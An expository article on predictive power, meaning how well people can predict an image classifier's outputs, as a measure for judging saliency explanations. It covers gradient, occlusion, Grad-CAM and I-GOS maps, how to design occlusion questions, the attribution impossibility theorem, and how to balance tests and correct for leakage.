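# Predictive Power as a Measure of Human Understanding of Image Classifiers, and Its Use in Evaluating Saliency Explanations

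## What predictive power measures and where the idea comes from

An image classifier is a trained program that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird or breeds of dog. Most classifiers in this line of research are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. The filters contain millions of numbers, and reading them tells a person very little about why the network classified one photograph as a goldfinch and another as a canary. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods. The most common explanation is a saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, which shows how much each region of the image contributed to the classifier's output.

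Predictive power is a person's ability to predict a classifier's output on inputs they have not seen. Measuring it is a way to check whether an explanation has helped that person understand the classifier.

A goldfinch photograph in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why such a check might be useful. VGGNet, a convolutional network from 2014, classifies the photograph correctly, and two saliency methods each produce a map for it. A viewer of either map knows the predicted class and roughly which part of the picture mattered, but not what VGGNet would output if that part were covered, or for another photograph. Shitole and colleagues found three other regions, which a viewer of the maps might well dismiss, that were each enough on their own for VGGNet to output "goldfinch" with high confidence. A viewer who concluded that VGGNet needs the highlighted part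 would be wrong, and probably wouldn't notice until asked to predict an output.

### How saliency maps assign importance

Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ assigns each class $c$ a probability $f_c(x)$, called its confidence in $c$. The class with the highest confidence is the predicted class. Most networks first compute a raw score $S_c(x)$ for every class and then convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Some saliency methods use the raw score and others use the confidence. Confidence in a class can change even when its raw score doesn't, because it also rises when the score of a rival class falls.

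Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image, ran the classifier at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", since the ball was still visible. The version in *Grad-CAM* (2016) records the original score minus the score with region $R$ masked, or $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus R})$, at each position. This difference can be negative, because the hidden region may have held evidence for a competing class. The map also depends on the size of the mask. *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

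A gradient map replaces the large change with a tiny one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, with colour channels $k$, the map holds

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|.$$

A large value means a slight change to the pixel would move the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, whereas occlusion takes a forward pass for every position of the square.

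Gradient maps tend to look noisy. One possible cause is that the derivative jumps about at scales too small for a person to see, and SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, made $n$ copies of the image, added random noise to each, and averaged the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

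They thought noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel value range looked best, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Another weakness of gradients is saturation: a feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it flattens at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ gives $x$ no credit at all. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$ (usually a black one) to the real image:

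$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the credits over all pixels sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

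Grad-CAM works on an internal layer of the network instead of the pixels, usually the last convolutional layer. The layer consists of channels $A^k$, each a small grid that records where some learned pattern occurs. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the steps, one computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, averages that gradient over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per channel, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

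$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The map is coarse, 7 by 7 cells in Shitole and colleagues' experiments, and software enlarges it to fit the photograph.

I-GOS searches for a map. It builds on a method from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, who looked for the smallest part of an image whose deletion makes the score collapse. The unknown is a mask $m$ with a value between 0 (replace this pixel with a blurred version) and 1 (keep it). With $\tilde{x}$ for the blurred image, the search minimises

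$$S_c\big(x \odot m + \tilde{x} \odot (1-m)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{TV}(m).$$

The first term is the score of the partly blurred image, the second penalises deleting too much, and the third penalises ragged masks. Gradient descent on this objective is slow and can get stuck. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) replaces the ordinary gradient of the first term with the integrated gradient, which points more directly towards the fully blurred image, where the score is known to be low. The method usually needed only 10 to 20 steps.

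"Important" can mean different things in different saliency maps. A bright pixel in a gradient map is one where a tiny change matters, while a bright cell in an occlusion map is one whose removal matters when everything else stays in place. Neither map shows the effect of changing several regions together. Suppose a goldfinch's head and wing are each enough for a confident classification. Covering either one alone then barely changes the confidence, so an occlusion map may leave both dark. The map would accurately record the effect of covering each part, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that neither part matters to the classifier.

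### The definition

Let $D$ be a stated set of inputs that a person has not seen, $\psi(x)$ the person's prediction for input $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's actual output. Predictive power is the probability that the two agree:

$$\Pr_{x \in D}\big[\psi(x) = f(x)\big].$$

The output can be the predicted class or the answer to a narrower question about confidence. Shitole and colleagues, who named the measure, defined it only for a new set of patches $N$ from an image the person already knows, with the rest of the image hidden. The person has to predict $f_c(N)$. Because people are poor at guessing numerical values, the researchers instead asked whether $f_c(N_1) > f_c(N_2)$ for two such sets.

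The definition must specify the set $D$, because a person may predict a classifier well on partly hidden goldfinches and badly on new photographs of wolves. Scores also depend on whether people may decline to answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) required participants to make a prediction for every input, so that explanations that apply to very few inputs gained no advantage. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which applies the idea to language models, uses a measure called precision that counts only the cases where the explanation implies an answer. The two rules can give very different scores. If an explanation settles one in ten two-way questions, always correctly, and leaves the person guessing on the other nine, its precision is 100 percent, but the person scores about 55 percent when required to answer every question.

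Participants are scored on whether they predict the classifier's output, regardless of the true label. Suppose a classifier meant to separate huskies from wolves has learned to output "wolf" whenever there is snow. For an image of a husky in snow, "wolf" is scored as correct and "husky" as wrong, even though the animal is a husky.

Researchers often confuse predicting a network's answer with naming the object correctly, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group that developed I-GOS and ran the goldfinch study. People and well-trained networks are both very good at recognising objects, so their answers usually match even when the people know nothing about the network. If each is right on 95 percent of a test set, they must agree on at least 90 percent of it. The same group showed non-experts visual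 explanations from a network that separates five similar kinds of gull, and the people's accuracy at naming the gulls rose from 56 to 72 percent. The explanations helped, but this gain measures what people learned about gulls rather than about the network. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, the group suggested asking people to predict the answers of several networks that differ in accuracy.

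### From rules that predict to people who predict

Fong and Vedaldi defined an explanation as a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs. The rule's expected error can be measured like that of any other predictor, and they used it to measure the explanation's faithfulness. Their simplest example is a classifier that outputs +1 for robins. One rule for it is "the output is +1 exactly when the image shows a robin". This rule's error equals the classifier's own error rate, so the rule is accurate if the classifier is, but only someone who did not know what the classifier was for would learn anything from it. A participant who simply names the bird is applying the same rule.

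Fong and Vedaldi's second example is the rule that if one image is a rotated copy of another, the classifier gives both the same output. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge this rule, because a version restricted to rotations of zero degrees is always correct but uninformative. They therefore wanted the rule that covers the largest angle while still predicting well. More generally, they proposed that a program should search a pool of candidate rules for one that is accurate, simple and informative.

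A gradient map also amounts to a prediction that the classifier's output changes linearly near the image $x_0$, $f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \langle \nabla f(x_0), x - x_0\rangle$. Fong and Vedaldi used this interpretation to criticise gradient maps. If the classifier is linear, the prediction is perfect, but the gradient is the same for every image, so the map shows nothing specific to $x_0$.

The rule makes these predictions without any human involvement, and Fong and Vedaldi called it a "meta-predictor", a predictor of a predictor. Two months earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had proposed having people make the predictions in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sorted evaluations into three levels: experts doing their real work, lay people doing simplified tasks, and formal proxies with no people. For the middle level they proposed forward simulation, in which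 a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the person knows the input and the output and must say what change to the input would lead to a different, specified output. They allowed for variants of this, and later researchers have mostly had the experimenter change the input and the person predict the result, as in Shitole and colleagues' questions about hidden patches.

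Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, kept the term "meta-predictor" but applied it to the person instead of the rule. Participants study images with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predict its output on new images without seeing explanations, a task called forward simulation. Applying the term to the person changes what counts as a good explanation, because people must be able to use it. A complete list of a classifier's parameters would be a rule with no error, but nobody could use it. A crude summary is easy to use but may be wrong. Either fault leads to poor predictions, so researchers cannot tell from a low score alone which one an explanation has.

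Researchers still use this definition, though they have moved on from the classifiers they first tried it on. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats it in discussing large vision models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess a language model's answer to an altered question, first without and then with an explanation of the model's original answer. It attributes any improvement in the guesses to the explanation.

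### What it was meant to replace

Before anyone asked people to predict a classifier's output, researchers commonly asked whether people trusted or liked an explanation, or judged the maps by eye themselves. Doshi-Velez and Kim still listed a preference test as an option, with people choosing the better of two explanations. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might accurately show what the network uses.

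A map can also look good for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the map's crisp edges come from the photograph. Qi and colleagues cite a proof that two popular methods with sharp output, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, essentially recover parts of the input image. The Oregon State group saw the effect on trust in many of its user studies, where simple heatmaps made people trust a network more but left their ability to predict its output unchanged or even reduced it. The retrospective gives no figures for these effects, so their size is unclear.

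The other common measure was agreement with outlines or boxes that people had drawn around the object. This assumes that the classifier uses the object, which is often what is in doubt. Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with a respectable 46.4 percent error against the winner's 29.9. But an accurate map of the snow-dependent wolf classifier would highlight the snow and score badly. In a milder case, Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, and they thought the surroundings might well contribute to the classification. Colin and colleagues also point to earlier work in which agreement with human annotations did not correlate with how much the maps helped people make decisions. Automatic faithfulness scores,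 which delete or insert pixels and record the change in confidence, don't need outlines, but they don't involve people at all.

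## Writing the questions: predicting the effect of hidden image regions

A person who has seen one photograph and the classifier's output for it still has a great many unfamiliar inputs ahead, because every way of covering part of the photograph makes a new one. Shitole and colleagues built their test from such inputs. They cut the image $x$ into a grid of patches that do not overlap. A subset $N$ of the patches stands for a version of the image in which only those patches are visible. Let $m_N$ be a mask that equals 1 on the visible patches and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be whatever fills the covered area, such as plain black. Then

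$$f_c(N) = f_c\big(x \odot m_N + b \odot (1-m_N)\big),$$

where $c$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the whole image. One run of the classifier gives the value.

In an occlusion question, a person predicts $f_c(N)$ for subsets they have not seen. The set $D$ in the definition of predictive power here consists of partly covered versions of images the person knows. Shitole and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 patches is either visible or hidden, so one photograph has $2^{49}$ subsets, about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$. Running the classifier on all of them at a thousand per second would take nearly 18,000 years. Any test can include only a tiny share of them, so the score depends heavily on which subsets the researcher picks.

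People find it hard to guess confidences, and their guesses would be awkward to score. Someone who answers 0.7 when the confidence is 0.8 deserves some credit, but the researcher would need a rule for how much. Asking only whether $f_c(N_1) > f_c(N_2)$ avoids this, and a person who guesses at random gets about half the questions right. However, this question doesn't test whether participants know the size of the difference. A participant who imagines confidences of 0.51 and 0.50 gets full marks when the real ones are 0.9 and 0.1.

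Participants never see this notation. Shitole and colleagues showed two partly covered pictures and asked which one the classifier would be more likely to put in the same class as the original. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) told crowdworkers that a machine "favoured" some images and asked which of two it would favour more. This question has the same form, but it concerned the activation of a single unit inside the network rather than the confidence in a class.

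The researcher has to decide whether the question is about the raw score or the confidence, because the two can rank $N_1$ and $N_2$ differently. Suppose a network has only two classes, goldfinch and canary. Their raw scores are 10 and 9 with $N_1$ visible, and 8 and 4 with $N_2$ visible. The raw goldfinch score is higher with $N_1$, but the goldfinch confidence is higher with $N_2$, at 0.98 against 0.73, because the canary score drops by more than the goldfinch score.

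### One image or the general rule

Occlusion questions test narrower knowledge than questions about new photographs. People need some idea of the classifier's general rule to predict the class of a new photograph, but they can predict the effect of covering the bird's head in a photograph they have studied if they know only how the classifier treats that photograph. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly distinguished global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns hold in general, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one decision, such as the refusal of a particular loan. They thought global interpretability might matter more for finding bias and local interpretability for justifying a decision.

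Someone can know a classifier's general rule and still be unable to answer some occlusion questions. For example, a person who knows that a classifier outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow can predict its output on most new photographs, and can predict that covering the snow will matter, but may not know how much snow must stay visible for the output to remain "wolf".

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original wording of counterfactual simulation, people choose the change to the input, whereas in an occlusion question the researcher makes it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* made this switch for text and tabular data because people's own edits are hard to collect at scale, and Zimmermann and colleagues offered participants two ready-made occlusions for the same reason.

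People have to search for a change that alters the classifier's output, but not when they are only predicting the effect of a given change. Someone who could predict the effect of every occlusion could find a change that works by going through them all, but knowing one such change may not help a person predict the effect of any other. Scoring is also harder when people make the change themselves, because covering the whole photograph nearly always alters the output and takes no understanding, so the researcher has to reward small changes.

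### A worked example with four patches

In an invented example, a photograph shows two goldfinches, one spread across patches A and B and the other across C and D. The classifier's confidence in "goldfinch" is 0.9 if at least one whole bird is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

An occlusion map made by hiding one patch at a time is blank. With A hidden, C and D still show a whole bird, so the confidence stays at 0.9 and A gets an importance of zero. B, C and D also get zero, for the same reason.

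Shapley values do better, up to a point. The Shapley value of a patch is the average rise in confidence when that patch appears, taken over every order in which one could uncover the patches. Four patches have 24 orders. Uncovering A raises the confidence, by 0.8, only if B is already visible and C and D are not both visible. The patches uncovered before A must therefore be B alone, B and C, or B and D. Two orders fit each case, which makes six in all, and A's Shapley value is

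$$\frac{6}{24} \times 0.8 = 0.2.$$

By symmetry, every patch gets 0.2. The four values add up to 0.8, so the map accounts for the whole difference in confidence between the full image and the covered one. A viewer who wants to predict the confidence for some subset of patches might reasonably start from 0.1 and add 0.2 for each visible patch.

| Visible patches | Actual confidence | Prediction from adding Shapley values |
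|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The occlusion question here is whether {A, B} or {A, C} scores higher. The Shapley values imply that they score equally, but the classifier's confidence is 0.9 for {A, B} and 0.1 for {A, C}.

Reading the maps differently would not help. Another classifier could have confidence 0.9 when A and C are both visible or B and D are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Its one-patch occlusion map is also blank and its Shapley values are also 0.2 each, but the right answer to the question is {A, C}. Any rule that turns these maps into an answer must give the same answer for both classifiers, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

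A map does not come with instructions for combining patches, so the viewer chose to add the values. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* reports a similar problem with language models. Annotators disagreed about whether a model's explanation settled the new question "Can turtles outlive sharks?". Some thought it did, because it implied a general method of comparing lifespans, and others thought it did not, because it gave neither animal's lifespan. To reduce such disagreements, the paper's precision measure counts only answers that the explanation logically entails. By that standard, the Shapley map gives no answer about {A, B} and {A, C}.

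A reader can answer this question immediately from a list of sufficient sets. Shitole and colleagues call a set of patches a minimal sufficient explanation if it keeps at least 90 percent of the confidence for the whole image and no smaller set within it does. Here the threshold is 0.81, and the minimal sufficient explanations are {A, B} and {C, D}. Since {A, B} is on the list and {A, C} contains neither entry, {A, B} scores higher. The list also shows which patches to hide to bring the confidence below 0.81. This requires hiding at least one patch from each bird, so the smallest choices are A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D.

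The list is unusually helpful in this example because the confidence takes only two values and the list is complete. If the list left out {C, D}, a viewer would have no reason to rank {C, D} above {A, C}. In a real network, two sets that both miss the threshold may score 0.6 and 0.3, and a viewer couldn't tell from the list alone which scores higher. The structured attention graphs that Shitole and colleagues tested add some of these lower values.

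### The impossibility theorem

Two classifiers with identical four-patch maps differed in the behavior the question was about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods has this problem for features that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel.

An attribution method gives each feature $j$ of an example $x$ a number $\Phi_j$. Many methods compare $x$ with a baseline $\mu$, which may be a single black image, as is usual for Integrated Gradients, or the training data, as in SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorem concerns methods with two properties. One is completeness, familiar from Integrated Gradients, with the average output over the baseline in place of the output for a single baseline image:

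$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

The other is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. Integrated Gradients also has both for sufficiently smooth models, although Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original claim that it is always complete is false.

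The user in the theorem wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ varies within $\delta$ of its current value. The two candidate behaviours are $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, for example "the output stays flat" and "the output rises". The user sees the attributions for $x$ and must choose between the candidates, using any rule, including a random one.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range in question. A black baseline does this as long as the question is about changes that stop short of black. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that match either candidate inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions.

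Let the specificity of the user's rule be the lowest probability of correctly choosing $g^{(0)}$, over all models that behave that way, and let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly choosing $g^{(1)}$ over all models that behave that way. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. Always choosing $g^{(1)}$ gives 0 and 1, which also reaches it. So in the worst case, looking at the attributions is no better than guessing.

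A model with one pixel shows why. The pixel's brightness can range from 0 (black, the baseline) to 1 and is now 0.5, and a user wants to know how the output changes between 0.4 and 0.6. Consider three models that each output 0.1 at black and 0.9 at the present brightness. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the first stays at 0.9, the second rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and the third falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Below 0.4, each follows a straight line down to its value at black. Completeness requires an attribution of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in all three, so a user who sees 0.8 cannot tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The proof handles many features by adding together one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its own attribution.

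If the climbing model output 0.9 at black instead of 0.1, its attribution would drop to zero, but its behaviour near the present brightness would stay the same. A zero attribution therefore does not show that the output is insensitive to the feature. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analysed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

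#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover every occlusion question. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, so it can apply to a whole patch of pixels, but only if the changes stay within a range that leaves some of the baseline outside. This condition fails when the attribution method uses a black baseline and the question is about painting the patch black, because the change reaches the baseline. In a model that adds up the contributions of its patches, the attribution would then exactly equal the effect of hiding the patch. The attribution map fails in the four-patch example because the patches work in combination, which can make an attribution map fail even when the theorem does not apply.

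It is also a worst-case result. The user's rule will fail on some model the network could represent, but training might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and under a mild condition on the baseline, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

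They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked two things about individual features: whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method they tried was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The networks and images were small, and the questions were about changes to single pixels, so these findings do not carry over directly to patches of a full-sized photograph. Still, the results are evidence that the theorem matters for models people would train.

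The theorem has several limits. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete, and the same paper proves that they identify sensitivity correctly for small enough changes. Linear models cause no difficulty for most methods. The theorem also assumes a user who has only the attributions, while a participant in a user study sees the photograph too and knows something about birds. It does not apply to methods that search for regions whose removal or preservation changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues include Fong and Vedaldi's masks, I-GOS and structured attention graphs among these, and add that nobody had yet established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

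They suggest running the model many times. To check whether an output depends on ten pixels of a watermark, for example, one can try random values for those pixels and see whether the output changes. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1 percent effect from a 5 percent change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A single occlusion question needs only two runs, which is how researchers obtain the correct answers. An engineer who only wants to know what a covered patch does can cover it and run the classifier. Researchers ask people these questions to find out what they have understood.

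### Choosing patches, fills and pairs

Patch size determines how small a region a question can test. Shitole and colleagues chose a 7 by 7 grid because Grad-CAM works at that resolution and because a finer grid would have required too much computation in their search for sufficient sets. Each patch covers about 2 percent of the image. Zimmermann and colleagues covered a single square of 90 by 90 pixels, whose sides are 40 percent as long as the image's and whose area equals about eight of those patches. A large square has a noticeable effect on the network but cannot test a beak separately from an eye. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely an occlusion can cover the part that drives the response.

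Each question must specify the fill $b$, because $f_c(N)$ is undefined without it. Shitole and colleagues used black in their main experiments and tried a heavily blurred copy of the image in an appendix. With the blur, sufficient sets of a given size accounted for more of the images. They guessed that black patches create false edges, which lower the classifier's confidence. They also slightly rounded the outlines of the visible regions to make the network less likely to respond to sharp corners as if they were features. Zimmermann and colleagues filled the square with the average colour of the pixels it covered.

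Each of these fills can itself affect the classifier's output. Black removes the original content but adds edges. A blur avoids the edges but leaves some colour behind, and a yellow smear where the goldfinch was may still raise the classifier's score for goldfinch. An average colour can leave the same hint and still has a visible border. Whichever fill the researcher picks, participants should see exactly the image the classifier received, or they will be predicting its output for a different image.

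The gap between the two scores largely determines how hard a question is. If the confidences are 0.912 and 0.911, one answer is correct, but a useful understanding of the classifier would not help a person choose it. Zimmermann and colleagues used the largest gap each photograph allowed. They tried every position of the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. The gaps still varied widely as a share of the original activation, and people tended to do better where the gap was larger. Selecting for large gaps gives a clear signal, but the resulting score measures performance on each image's starkest contrast and will probably overstate how well people would do on random pairs. Shitole and colleagues report neither the gaps in their questions nor how they sampled the pairs, so it is hard to know how difficult their questions were.

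Random sampling also lets participants answer most questions by counting visible patches. In the four-patch example, 7 of the 16 subsets score 0.9 and 9 score 0.1, which gives 63 pairs with different scores. In 55 of them, the higher-scoring subset has more visible patches. A participant who counted patches and guessed on the other eight pairs would get about 94 percent right on average without knowing which patches belong together. If both subsets must have the same number of visible patches, only the eight informative pairs remain, and counting does no better than chance.

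Real photographs allow subtler shortcuts. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that use no information about the unit. Choosing the picture in which the square hid the less varied region was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the one that left more of the main object visible. Crowdworkers who saw no explanatory images scored 60 percent, and those who saw images that strongly activate the unit scored about 67 percent. People could therefore have achieved much of their above-chance accuracy just by guessing that networks respond to prominent objects. A researcher can weaken such a shortcut by including enough pairs where it gives the wrong answer.

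Questions about whether an output will change also need balancing. Small edits often don't change the predicted class, so a participant could score well by always answering "no change". *Evaluating Explainable AI* sampled its edited inputs so that half kept the original prediction, and told participants this.

Using only unseen subsets stops participants from reading the answer off the explanation, but the scores of some unseen subsets are still easy to work out. A participant who has seen that {A, B} scores 0.9 can easily infer that {A, B, C} scores at least 0.9, at least when revealing more of the object does not lower the confidence.

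### The objection that occluded images are unnatural

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never processed one mostly covered by black squares. Its output for such an image may depend on the squares themselves, so an explanation that is accurate for ordinary photographs could still score badly on occlusion questions. Shitole and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence did depend on what covered the hidden regions, since it differed between black and blurred fills even when the visible content was the same.

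Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much their occlusions disturbed the network by comparing its five most likely classes before and after they covered part of the image. The two sets overlapped for 97.8 percent of the images. This is reassuring about their own items, but overlap is a lenient standard. Their square also hid only about a sixth of the image, whereas showing only ten patches of a 7 by 7 grid hides about four fifths.

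*Evaluating Explainable AI* gives a different reply, in defence of its own altered film reviews. The program that edited them produced sentences such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. The paper argues that the model will handle such an input in some way, and that the aim was to assess all of the model's possible behaviour. Likewise, an occlusion question has a definite answer however strange the image looks, because the classifier still outputs $f_c(N)$, and a person who predicts that output has predicted the classifier correctly.

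That is a good answer to the objection that the questions are meaningless, but it does not show that someone who predicts the classifier's response to half-covered goldfinches also knows what it relies on in whole ones. A researcher who wants to draw that conclusion could compute each answer with two different fills and discard any pair whose order changes between them. The remaining questions would still use unusual images, but their answers would not depend on which of the two fills the researcher chose.

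## Setting up a fair comparison between explanation methods

Even with well-chosen questions, the explanation may have contributed little to a participant's score of 70 percent. The participant may have recognised the animal in the image and assumed that the classifier did too, or improved with practice. Researchers have to design the study to separate the effect of the explanation from these other sources of correct answers.

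### Prior knowledge of the objects

If a classifier of huskies and wolves is right on 90 percent of photographs, a participant who just names each animal correctly will predict 90 percent of its outputs. An explanation could add at most ten percentage points, and only on the photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

The usual remedy is to choose test images so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Let $q$ be the share of test images that the classifier gets right, and let $h$ be the probability that the participant names the animal correctly. With two classes, the participant and the classifier agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $h$ is the same whether or not the classifier is right, the rate of agreement is

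$$qh + (1-q)(1-h).$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $h = 1$, this is 90 percent. With $q = 0.5$, it is 50 percent for every value of $h$, so a dog expert and a novice get the same score if they only name the animal.

In practice $h$ may vary, because people and classifiers can have trouble with the same blurry photographs. If a participant correctly names 95 percent of the animals in images the classifier gets right, but only 75 percent in images it gets wrong, they will match its output on $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 60$ percent of a balanced test. Balancing doesn't remove this advantage, so the researcher still needs a control group without explanations.

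The two outputs need balancing as well. If the classifier outputs "wolf" for most of the test images, a participant can do well by always answering "wolf". *Evaluating Explainable AI* used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In the husky example, this means equal numbers of huskies classified correctly, huskies classified as wolves, wolves classified correctly and wolves classified as huskies. A participant who always names the actual animal is then right 50 percent of the time, and so is one who gives the same answer every time.

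A score on a balanced test doesn't estimate how well people would predict the classifier on ordinary photographs, because the test contains far more of the classifier's errors. Suppose participants predict 80 percent of outputs when the classifier is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. Their balanced score is 65 percent, but they would score 77 percent on photographs where the classifier is right 90 percent of the time. If researchers report the two accuracies separately, readers can calculate either score.

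### Showing the explanation during the test or only before it

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the answer on the test item. For example, a saliency map could mark the upper half of the photograph whenever the classifier outputs "wolf" and the lower half whenever it outputs "husky". After a few examples, a participant who sees the map during the test can answer every question correctly. But they have learned nothing about how the classifier works, and could not predict its output for another photograph without the map. A study that shows maps during the test would rank this useless map first.

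Genuine explanations can also leak the classifier's output. For example, *Evaluating Explainable AI* used explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input. These explanations included a predicted probability, which nearly always reveals the output. The paper therefore criticised Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation of the same input whose output they have to predict.

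One solution is to show explanations only during training. In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted outputs for new inputs without explanations. Knowing the upper-half code would not help in such a test, because participants would have no map to decode.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used the same separation and checked that it worked. Most of their "students" were language models that learned to imitate a classifier of film reviews from training reviews in which some words were highlighted as an explanation. They included a trivial explanation, the text equivalent of the upper-half and lower-half map, that highlighted the first tenth of the words if the classifier's output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. With 1,000 training reviews, one student matched the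 classifier on 91.5 percent of new reviews after training without explanations, and on 82.8 percent after training with the trivial ones, probably because the highlights led it to focus on irrelevant opening words. With the most useful genuine method, it matched on 93.9 percent.

Showing explanations only during training makes the task harder for people. Some participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* had trouble remembering what they had learned because they could not look back at the examples. Colin and colleagues therefore kept the most recent training examples on the screen.

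The alternative is to leave the explanation visible and correct the score for leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, did this for explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. Let $G_1$ be the average gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input on leaking items, and $G_0$ the same gain on the other items. The adjusted score is

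$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(G_0 + G_1).$$

If 80 of 100 items leak and gain 40 points on average, while the other 20 gain 5 on average, the ordinary average gain is 33 points. The adjusted score is 22.5 because it weights the two groups equally, regardless of their size.

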